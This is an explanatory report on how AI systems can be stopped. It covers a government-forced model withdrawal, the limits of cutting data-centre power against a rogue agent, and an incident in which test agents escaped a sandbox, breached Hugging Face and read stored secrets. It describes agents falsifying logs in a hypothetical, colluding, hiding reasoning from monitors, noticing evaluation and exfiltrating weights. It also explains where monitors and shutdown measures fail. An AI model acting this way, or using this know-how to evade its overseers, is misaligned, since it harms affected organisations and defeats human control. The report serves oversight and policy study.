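The government had no other authority ready to use. An executive order from earlier that month set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government before release. As Perez notes, the order doesn't specify who may halt a deployment, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory approval in advance. Officials nevertheless complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it. Members of Congress have since proposed emergency-shutdown powers, but in June the stop depended on a contested reading of export law and on Anthropic's willingness to comply first and argue afterwards. A developer that went to court first might have kept its model running for as long as a judge allowed.

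There was no agreed trigger either. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that the industry had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
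- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find the technique

The criteria give conflicting results for Amazon's finding. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the technique added almost no capability. But the technique was apparently simple. The blogger thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that it consisted essentially of the words "fix this code", which would suggest a high score for discoverability. Such a standard can settle a dispute only if the parties also agree beforehand how to weight the criteria and what score requires a stop. Anthropic promises immediate action for the most severe class, and its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. By the time a case met that threshold, the intervention deadline for much of the damage would have passed.

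The same blogger holds that there was no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway because a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference. Anthropic objected that a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. Which argument is more persuasive depends largely on how long a mistaken stop lasts. Stopping on thin evidence would do little harm if the developer could expect its model back within a day or two once the alarm had proved false, but Fable 5 was gone for almost three weeks.

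This was partly because nobody had set conditions for restarting it. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) recounts that officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office joined the Commerce Department in the technical discussions that followed, although the order had needed no review by other agencies.

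The partial return on 26 June was provisional. In the letter permitting it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Perez sees merit in the sequence because access came back in stages and after new evidence, which most legal provisions for stopping AI don't arrange. But the officials and the company improvised those stages. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied the government, so another developer in the same position would not know what to fix. Anthropic reports that government researchers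 tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and judged both extraordinarily strong, so their judgment alone can't explain why the model was unsafe to offer on 12 June and safe on 30 June.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to withdraw versions of GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, but its experience shows a different limit. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but here too there was no agreed rule for acting on what people had noticed. OpenAI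 went ahead because its measurements and small-scale user trials looked good, and it had no release test for flattery.

The rollback met little resistance because it gave users back a version they had been content with a few days before. Users reacted very differently on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many protested, some of them deeply attached to the older model's manner. Removing GPT-4o had been technically trivial, and OpenAI's authority over its own product was undisputed, but within about a day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying customers.

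OpenAI was simplifying its product in August, not responding to a danger, so the reversal doesn't prove that it would have yielded over a serious safety problem. It shows how quickly people who depend on a model may put pressure on a company, and that the pressure falls on whoever has the power to restore the model. With Fable 5, that was mainly the government. The model had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models still worked, but Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) described the loss as deeply jarring for developers. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. French politicians concluded that a country relying on foreign AI can be cut off overnight.

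OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, the company said, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. OpenAI had waited until most people had moved to newer models. Waiting makes a withdrawal much easier, but a company can do it only when the withdrawal isn't urgent.

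## Cutting the power to a data centre

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their models within about a day because they controlled the computers and were willing to act. If a developer had lost control of a system, or refused to stop it, officials might try to cut the electricity to its data centre. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither US federal nor state authorities could do this quickly within the law, and that the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

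The paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concerns AI systems in the United States that have escaped human oversight. It leaves out misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the authorities can order the owner to act. It covers the sites where models run for users, not those where developers train them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites it covers are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

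### The ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
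| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could overcome this but takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, owner of the building | Officials must reach many private companies and block every route, using legal powers that are unsuitable or untested |
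| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The people on the upper rungs know the most about the system. A developer can examine what its model has been doing, while a utility's engineers know only how much electricity a building draws. The engineers could cut the power without the developer's help, but they would need someone else to tell them that they should.

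Cutting the power is the last measure and matters only if the others fail, which the paper says could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act because the system is acting autonomously. The system may have turned its own credentials and monitoring against the people in charge. Finally, people may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

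These failures may also occur together. If each of the first five rungs failed half the time, independently of the others, all five would fail together only about 3 percent of the time. But a capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard simultaneous failure as something a hostile system would try to cause.

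*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* makes a more hopeful case for the sixth rung as one of several layers of defence. Energy controls would be imperfect, but they might not fail at the same time as software controls. This is plausible for carrying out a stop, since an agent that has corrupted its developer's software may have no access to a utility's switches. It is less plausible for deciding to stop, because false records that reassure the developer would leave the utility with no reason to act either.

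### An agent on rented machines

According to Colgan and colleagues, officials would most want a power cut when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable machines and no developer can shut it down. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model for private use and trains it further to carry out commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on capacity the firm leases in a colocation centre, a building that houses many customers' computers.

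The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its machines. Rung 3 has therefore failed before anything goes wrong. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke, and rung 2 fails. It extracts payments presented as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also supplies the firm with false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows none of this, and rung 1 fails.

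Rung 4 looks more promising than the other rungs, although almost everything that made the June 2026 withdrawal quick is missing here. The colocation centre belongs to an ordinary company whose staff could disconnect one customer's machines without involving the grid. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial".

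The staff might hesitate because the firm is a paying customer, nothing looks wrong in its logs, and it may threaten to sue if they cut it off on a stranger's word. A judge could settle the matter, and Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if companies won't act voluntarily. A law protecting building owners who act in good faith on an official request might save more time than any new power over the grid, but it wouldn't remove the other reasons for delay. Vermeer doubts that companies would use even a very simple switch, because they would lose business and disrupt their work by shutting down a system.

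The example also assumes that somebody has found the machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a very capable system runs on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

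### Buildings designed to survive a power cut

Engineers usually design data centres to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over at once and carry the load until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which stores enough energy to cover the gap while a diesel engine starts.

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Grid authorities have described several such transfers to backup power in detail. *Incident Review* (2025), published by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes one on 10 July 2024. At about seven in the evening, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line. The attempts caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds.

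Many data centres nearby had controls that counted such drops and moved the site to backup power, typically after three within a minute. The third came sixteen seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid, and it stayed off for hours because sites with these controls return only when somebody reconnects them manually. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 data-centre connections that had each shed between 2 and 85 megawatts.

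PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, recorded another transfer of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a line failed in Northern Virginia and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to their own generators.

The data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid without anyone ordering it, so these events did not test a deliberate shutdown. But the equipment responds to a loss of voltage whatever the cause. If someone ordered the utility to cut the power, the equipment would respond the same way, and the computers would keep running for as long as the generators had fuel.

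Officials would therefore have to stop the generators too, by persuading the operator or sending somebody into the building. Anyone who could stop the generators could probably switch off the computers directly, so in such a building the sixth rung depends on the fourth.

Some sites lack this protection. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes an AI data centre with neither backup generators nor batteries. The site's designers rely on a local grid that is available 99.99 percent of the time, with less than an hour of interruption a year. Cutting the grid connection there should stop the machines immediately. Regulators could require other sites to be built the same way so that the grid could serve as an off-switch, but every accidental power failure would then stop the computers too.

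Disconnecting many data centres at once would also put the grid at risk. On 22 July, the first group's disconnection raised the voltage on the network, which caused a second group to switch to backup power. PJM took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits, and the grid suffered no serious harm. Officials would probably have to make a deliberate cut on that scale in stages, which would take longer.

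### Powers written for electricity shortages

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity law was not written for situations where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently, or where activity inside one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

Federal officials have one fast way to control data centres' electricity, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Energy Department has generally used it to let power stations run as much as possible during heat waves and cold snaps, according to Spotlight PA (2026). An order in July 2026 went further by allowing transmission companies, as a last resort, to curtail large customers so that homes would not lose power, S&P Global reports. On 2 July PJM warned such customers that they might have to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes.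 PJM never told them to switch, according to ReliabilityFirst. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a similar order in October.

Fifteen minutes would be fast enough for many emergencies. But the July order applied to data centres with backup generation. It was meant to free up electricity for other people while the computers kept running, so using it against a rogue agent would leave the agent running.

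An administration might try to stretch section 202(c) to cover an AI emergency, much as officials stretched export law in June. *The President and the Power Grid* recounts how the section has already been used to keep a Michigan power plant open past its planned retirement. It also suggests that the growing use of presidential power over the grid raises questions under recent Supreme Court rulings on emergency authority. A company that received a novel order could ask a judge to block it.

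Local governments could settle part of the question in advance by having data centre owners accept their authority to cut the power. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes that when cities approve a data centre's energy supply, they include a binding clause preserving their right to reduce or temporarily shut off that supply in an emergency. The institute has heat waves in mind, but a city could draft the clause to cover AI emergencies and on-site generators too.

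Colgan and colleagues concede that officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles, so their argument concerns a less dramatic case. This concession narrows their conclusion, since a utility's engineers can physically open a circuit breaker without a judge's permission. But the engineers would still need to believe that the emergency was real, and the agent in the example has spent weeks making everything look normal. Opening the breaker also wouldn't stop the data centre's generators.

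### Narrow and broad stops

The grid is one of many places where someone could interrupt an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides these places into levels, from hardware and buildings to software and communications networks. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or companies with the technical control to stop the system, who need not be its developers.

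A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. Somebody could block a single internet address or sever the connections among many, and could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Broader action may be justified when an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, but it does more damage to people uninvolved in the incident. In the colocation example, cutting off the whole building could take down the services of every other customer in it.

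Feldgoise and colleagues want officials who issue an order to know where the incident comes from, what least disruptive action would end it, who can take that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Officials could prepare some of these answers beforehand, for instance by keeping a tested list of contacts at data centres, but they would still need to investigate to learn which building to call about.

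The breadth of a stop also affects how much evidence should be required for it. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of the stop itself, which people bear even if the alarm is false. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a stop would prevent $100 million of harm. If shutting down the whole building costs $20 million, officials should be at least 20 percent confident that the alarm is genuine before doing so. If disconnecting one customer's machines costs $200,000, 0.2 percent confidence is enough. Officials who can disconnect a single customer can therefore act much earlier, on weaker evidence. This advantage shrinks if the agent also has machines elsewhere, because disconnecting that customer prevents less of the harm.

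This calculation covers honest mistakes but not abuse, since an official who wants to punish a company or silence a service doesn't care whether the alarm is genuine. A criminal who gained control of the switch could also use it to attack whoever depended on the system. Judicial review is the obvious protection against abuse by officials, but an emergency may not leave time for it. One compromise would let officials immediately order a stop of a few hours but require a judge's approval for anything longer. That would also limit the harm from a mistaken order.

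Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall about a different kind of switch. Every data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities each minute, and would stop working if the message didn't arrive. Backup power would no longer matter, and nobody would have to enter the building. But it would take years to replace the chips already in use, and the authorities would still need to know which ones to stop. A fault or an attack that interrupted the messages could also shut down every machine that relied on them.

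### What lawmakers have proposed

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) think that even the question of who should decide is unsettled. They find it unclear who would trigger the switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when their use would be justified.

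The complaint about execution applies only partly to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. This would make rung 3 more dependable for models that developers host themselves. It would help much less with the agent on rented machines, unless developers responded by keeping some control over the models they license to others.

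According to Hall, the bill was still in committee in mid-September. Representatives Ted Lieu and Tom Kean have promoted kill-switch legislation in the House, and senators have their own bill, S. 5417. CSET's analysis still described these measures as proposals on 12 November. Some of them would also authorise government officials to order a shutdown. That would settle part of the dispute over authority, but an official with a valid order would still have to find the machines and someone able to stop them.

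California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. The order therefore does not give the state a kill switch it can already use.

The British government had rejected calls for a kill switch a few days earlier. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from the objection that a country with such a switch would still be at the mercy of systems created in the United States. The objection is correct about American systems, since British officials can't switch off a data centre in Virginia, but a British switch could stop a dangerous agent running on British machines. Vermeer considers a global shutdown almost impossible, but thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

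### Whether the agent can leave first

All of this assumes that the agent is still in the data centre when the power goes off. Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and they add that some agents already seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

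How fast an agent can move depends on what it has to take with it. The program that directs an agent's work may be small, and it could restart on another computer and send its requests to a different model. An agent that needs its own model must also copy the model's weights, which are very large, and find chips powerful enough to run them.

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the agent can send data out of the building at 10 gigabits per second. A full copy takes a little over 13 minutes, so even the 15 minutes in PJM's warning would be too long, and a court order would come far too late. If the building's operator limits the agent's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days. The operator can impose that limit before any sign of trouble, without help from a judge or a utility, although customers who need to move large files would object.

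## Monitoring that raised an alarm: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the invented case of the agent on rented machines, the responsible firm saw nothing wrong because its logs were false. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI had working logs and alarms. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and nobody disputed its authority to stop them. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in.

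Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and went looking for them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

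### What people saw and what they decided

Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The last column shows time relative to the first confirmed exposure of Hugging Face's internal data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

| Date (2026) | What people saw | What they did | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continues | 46 days before |
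| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 4–5 July | The server that carries the messages fails, and a second alert leads responders to signs of a serious compromise | Staff take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it | 6 days before |
| 7 July | No new alarm | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | 4 days before |
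| About 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | It removes the intruder and publishes an account | 2 to 5 days after |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the intrusion | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | 6 days after |
| 19 July | A third alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were the source | It informs Hugging Face, and tells the public the next day | 9 days after |

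On 27 June, detection and attribution both worked, but the intervention chain failed at the decision stage, as it had at Davis station. OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice. Tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have reassured responders, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

Staff acted more forcefully on 5 July, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board, which one team had seen in May and the responders of 27 June had also identified. Their repair closed the known routes out of the test environment but did not change the agents, which found another route within about a day of the restart. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary published the same day, *The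 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses the stronger wording "should have".

The delay before staff acted on an alert mattered more than the time they took to respond. The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and reached Hugging Face's data about 76 hours later. The alert that staff acted on came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents regained access, and the first stops followed five hours and 34 minutes later. At that pace, if staff had acted on an alert when the agents regained access, the first stops would have come almost three days before the agents reached the data.

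Five and a half hours was still slow compared with the agents. By 14:43 on 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Each harm had its own intervention deadline, and OpenAI had missed the one for Hugging Face by more than a week. It missed others inside its own network while staff investigated the alert.

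Completing the stop took much longer than starting it, because OpenAI needed ten days to find every copy, even on its own computers. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more saved version, which had been handling little traffic. Unlike Fable 5, an internal model has no public users to notice that a copy is still running.

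Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models used to sort the company's security signals flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week. All three of OpenAI's alerts also came at weekends.

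When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had driven the attack. Of the two companies, only OpenAI could have switched off the agents, and for several days it didn't know what they had done. The companies were in contact during this time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts the customer enquiry of 17 July, two days before OpenAI's own alert. Willison (2026), a software developer who reconstructed the events from a conference talk, describes how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

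### Safeguards that covered other work

OpenAI already had better monitoring than the tools that raised these alerts, but used it elsewhere. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. The technical report describes what several of them would have done:

- Classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe.
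- "Auto-review", in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.
- The standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The classifier result is weaker evidence than it sounds because ExploitGym requires working attacks. A classifier that looks for attacks would flag an honest attempt at the test as readily as a break-in at another company, and using it to block attacks would have made the test impossible. Auto-review is more relevant because it checks an agent's actions before they happen and can treat actions outside the task differently from those within it.

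OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it acts. These covered many of the company's most important training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI says that the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident for its retrospective reviews. Monitors adjusted to one incident may do worse on the next. A page would also have required an effective response, and the response process had already failed once, on 27 June, after an alert had reached the right people.

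*Coverage* is the share of a system's activity that a monitor examines. A monitor with high coverage can still miss most of the dangerous behaviour. Suppose a monitor examines 95 percent of a company's AI activity and catches 90 percent of the dangerous behaviour it examines. If dangerous behaviour is spread evenly across all activity, the monitor catches about 86 percent of it. But if half of it occurs in the unexamined 5 percent, the monitor catches only 45 percent. Dangerous behaviour is likely to be concentrated in tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, and a company also has a technical reason to leave its usual protections out of those tests.

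Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar gap. In August it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. In August it began to require reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for results) or evaluation. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it was monitoring every such training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship.

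### Ten thousand alarms a day

Wider coverage brings more alarms, and most of them will be false. Take an invented company whose agents produce 10 million transcripts a day, of which 10 record something dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. With *N* transcripts, *D* of them dangerous, a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the daily totals are

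true alarms = cD = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms = f(N − D) = 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000.

The monitor correctly classifies 99.9 percent of harmless transcripts, yet only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, 10,000 alarms a day require about 1,667 hours of daily review, or 208 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

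A company with only 50 reviewers could check 2,400 alarms a day, or 24 percent. If it couldn't tell which alarms were most likely to be genuine, its reviewers would check about two of the nine genuine ones, and the working catch rate would drop from 90 percent to about 22 percent. The rest would join a queue that grows by more than 7,000 alarms a day. Buying a more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 percent adds less than one genuine alarm a day, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent reduces the workload to about 21 reviewers. But the usual way to get fewer false alarms from the same monitor is to make it less sensitive, which also lowers the catch rate.

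Another model can check the alarms first. If it passes on 95 percent of the genuine ones and 2 percent of the false ones, people receive about 209 alarms a day, of which roughly one in 24 is genuine. Four or five reviewers can handle that number, and the whole system still catches 8.55 of the 10 dangerous transcripts on average. OpenAI's October account describes a longer sequence of this type, with quick checks on the model's internal activity, then a model that reviews the flagged material, then agents that investigate it, and finally people.

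But some genuine alarms never reach a person, and the company can't tell from the remaining alarms how many it has lost. The 95 percent figure also has to hold for the alarms that matter. If the reviewing model comes from the same family as the agent and shares its blind spots, it may tend to clear the behaviour that its developers most need to know about.

The analysis so far assumes that the monitor only reports, but a monitor can also block an action before it happens, as auto-review does. Whether the harm occurs then no longer depends on the queue. Blocking would immediately stop the nine dangerous actions, along with 10,000 harmless ones. By the rule used above for power cuts (pH > C), with *p* now about 0.09 percent, blocking is worthwhile if the harm prevented is more than about 1,100 times the cost of a needless interruption. If an interruption wastes $5 of somebody's time, the threshold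 is roughly $5,600. The harm from a break-in at another company would easily exceed that, but most of what a coding agent might do wrong would cause less harm, which is a reason to block only certain kinds of action and merely record the others.

Blocking single actions isn't enough against a persistent agent, so a block also needs to pause the whole run. If a monitor catches 90 percent of attempts, an agent that makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one past it. OpenAI found that the agents in July rarely gave up on a task, and that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the test environment.

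OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts partly achieves this. A monitor pages staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. The company is also working on shutting down evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and says it has clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. But the rule works only if severe alerts are rare. A team that spends the full half hour on each alert, one after another, can handle 48 a day. If there are more, it must pause work it hasn't examined or make exceptions to the rule.

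### Misaligned agents or a careless company

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, made the incident the subject of its first brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. It is more concerned about *misalignment*, in which agents pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It thinks current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can reliably control today's agents, let alone more capable ones.

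Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the system didn't technically fail. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak or unenforced, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They argue that calling the result misalignment shifts the blame from the company to its product and invites technical repairs where ordinary corporate liability would do. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its intentions, since the text shows only what output was plausible given the training data and the context.

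Much of OpenAI's own evidence supports them. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The hundredfold difference that product instructions and software can make suggests that the company's choice of set-up mattered a great deal. People also let the test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July.

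The set-up doesn't explain everything. Some agents that came across the message board withdrew, and wrote that the activity was unethical. Another paused, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exceeding a task's limits, and that such behaviour grew more common during one of the research model's training runs. Whoever is to blame, a developer needs to understand these differences in behaviour to prevent a repetition. Misalignment doesn't excuse anyone either, because a company can be at fault both for building a misaligned agent and for ignoring its own alarms.

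The two readings differ more over future incidents than over this one. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped, the breach would not have happened. The threat of liability would give a company good reason to do so next time, and a reason to pay for reviewers. But liability can improve the response only when monitoring raises an alarm, and the panel worries that more capable agents will be harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity. Another difficulty, which Tucker and his co-authors say the brief itself raises, is that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover.

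### How long the reasoning will stay readable

To be useful for monitoring, an agent's written reasoning only has to predict what the agent will do, whether or not it expresses real intentions. In July it often did. OpenAI reports that the models were highly explicit in their reasoning, even about attempts to deceive the programs that graded them, and that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs available to its monitors.

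In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how this visibility might erode. AISI has since tracked this visibility in its tests of new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

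One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, whereas the best of the models tested earlier reached about six. Both times are estimates, and skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to planning an intrusion. Still, a monitor that reads written reasoning can't detect a plan short enough for the model to form without writing.

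Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a researcher tells them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and has no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. In simulated environments with weak protection, when a monitor had access only to the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones, but it caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

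These results matter most for short episodes. Monitoring remains useful against intrusions like the one in July, which lasted days, involved thousands of actions and depended on agents writing to one another. AISI considers monitors valuable where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

A company could easily fail to notice the decline. If the catch rate in the invented example fell from 90 to 60 percent, the monitor would miss four dangerous transcripts a day instead of one, but the total number of alarms would drop only from about 10,009 to 10,006. To measure the catch rate, a company has to test its monitors on cases it already knows are dangerous. The measured rate may still be wrong, because models may behave differently when tested. In 96 percent of its runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos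 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

OpenAI's October account lists tests of its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current activity. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how outsiders spent three weeks testing the system as it stood on 21 July and found a number of new weaknesses.

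## The legal duty to let a human press stop

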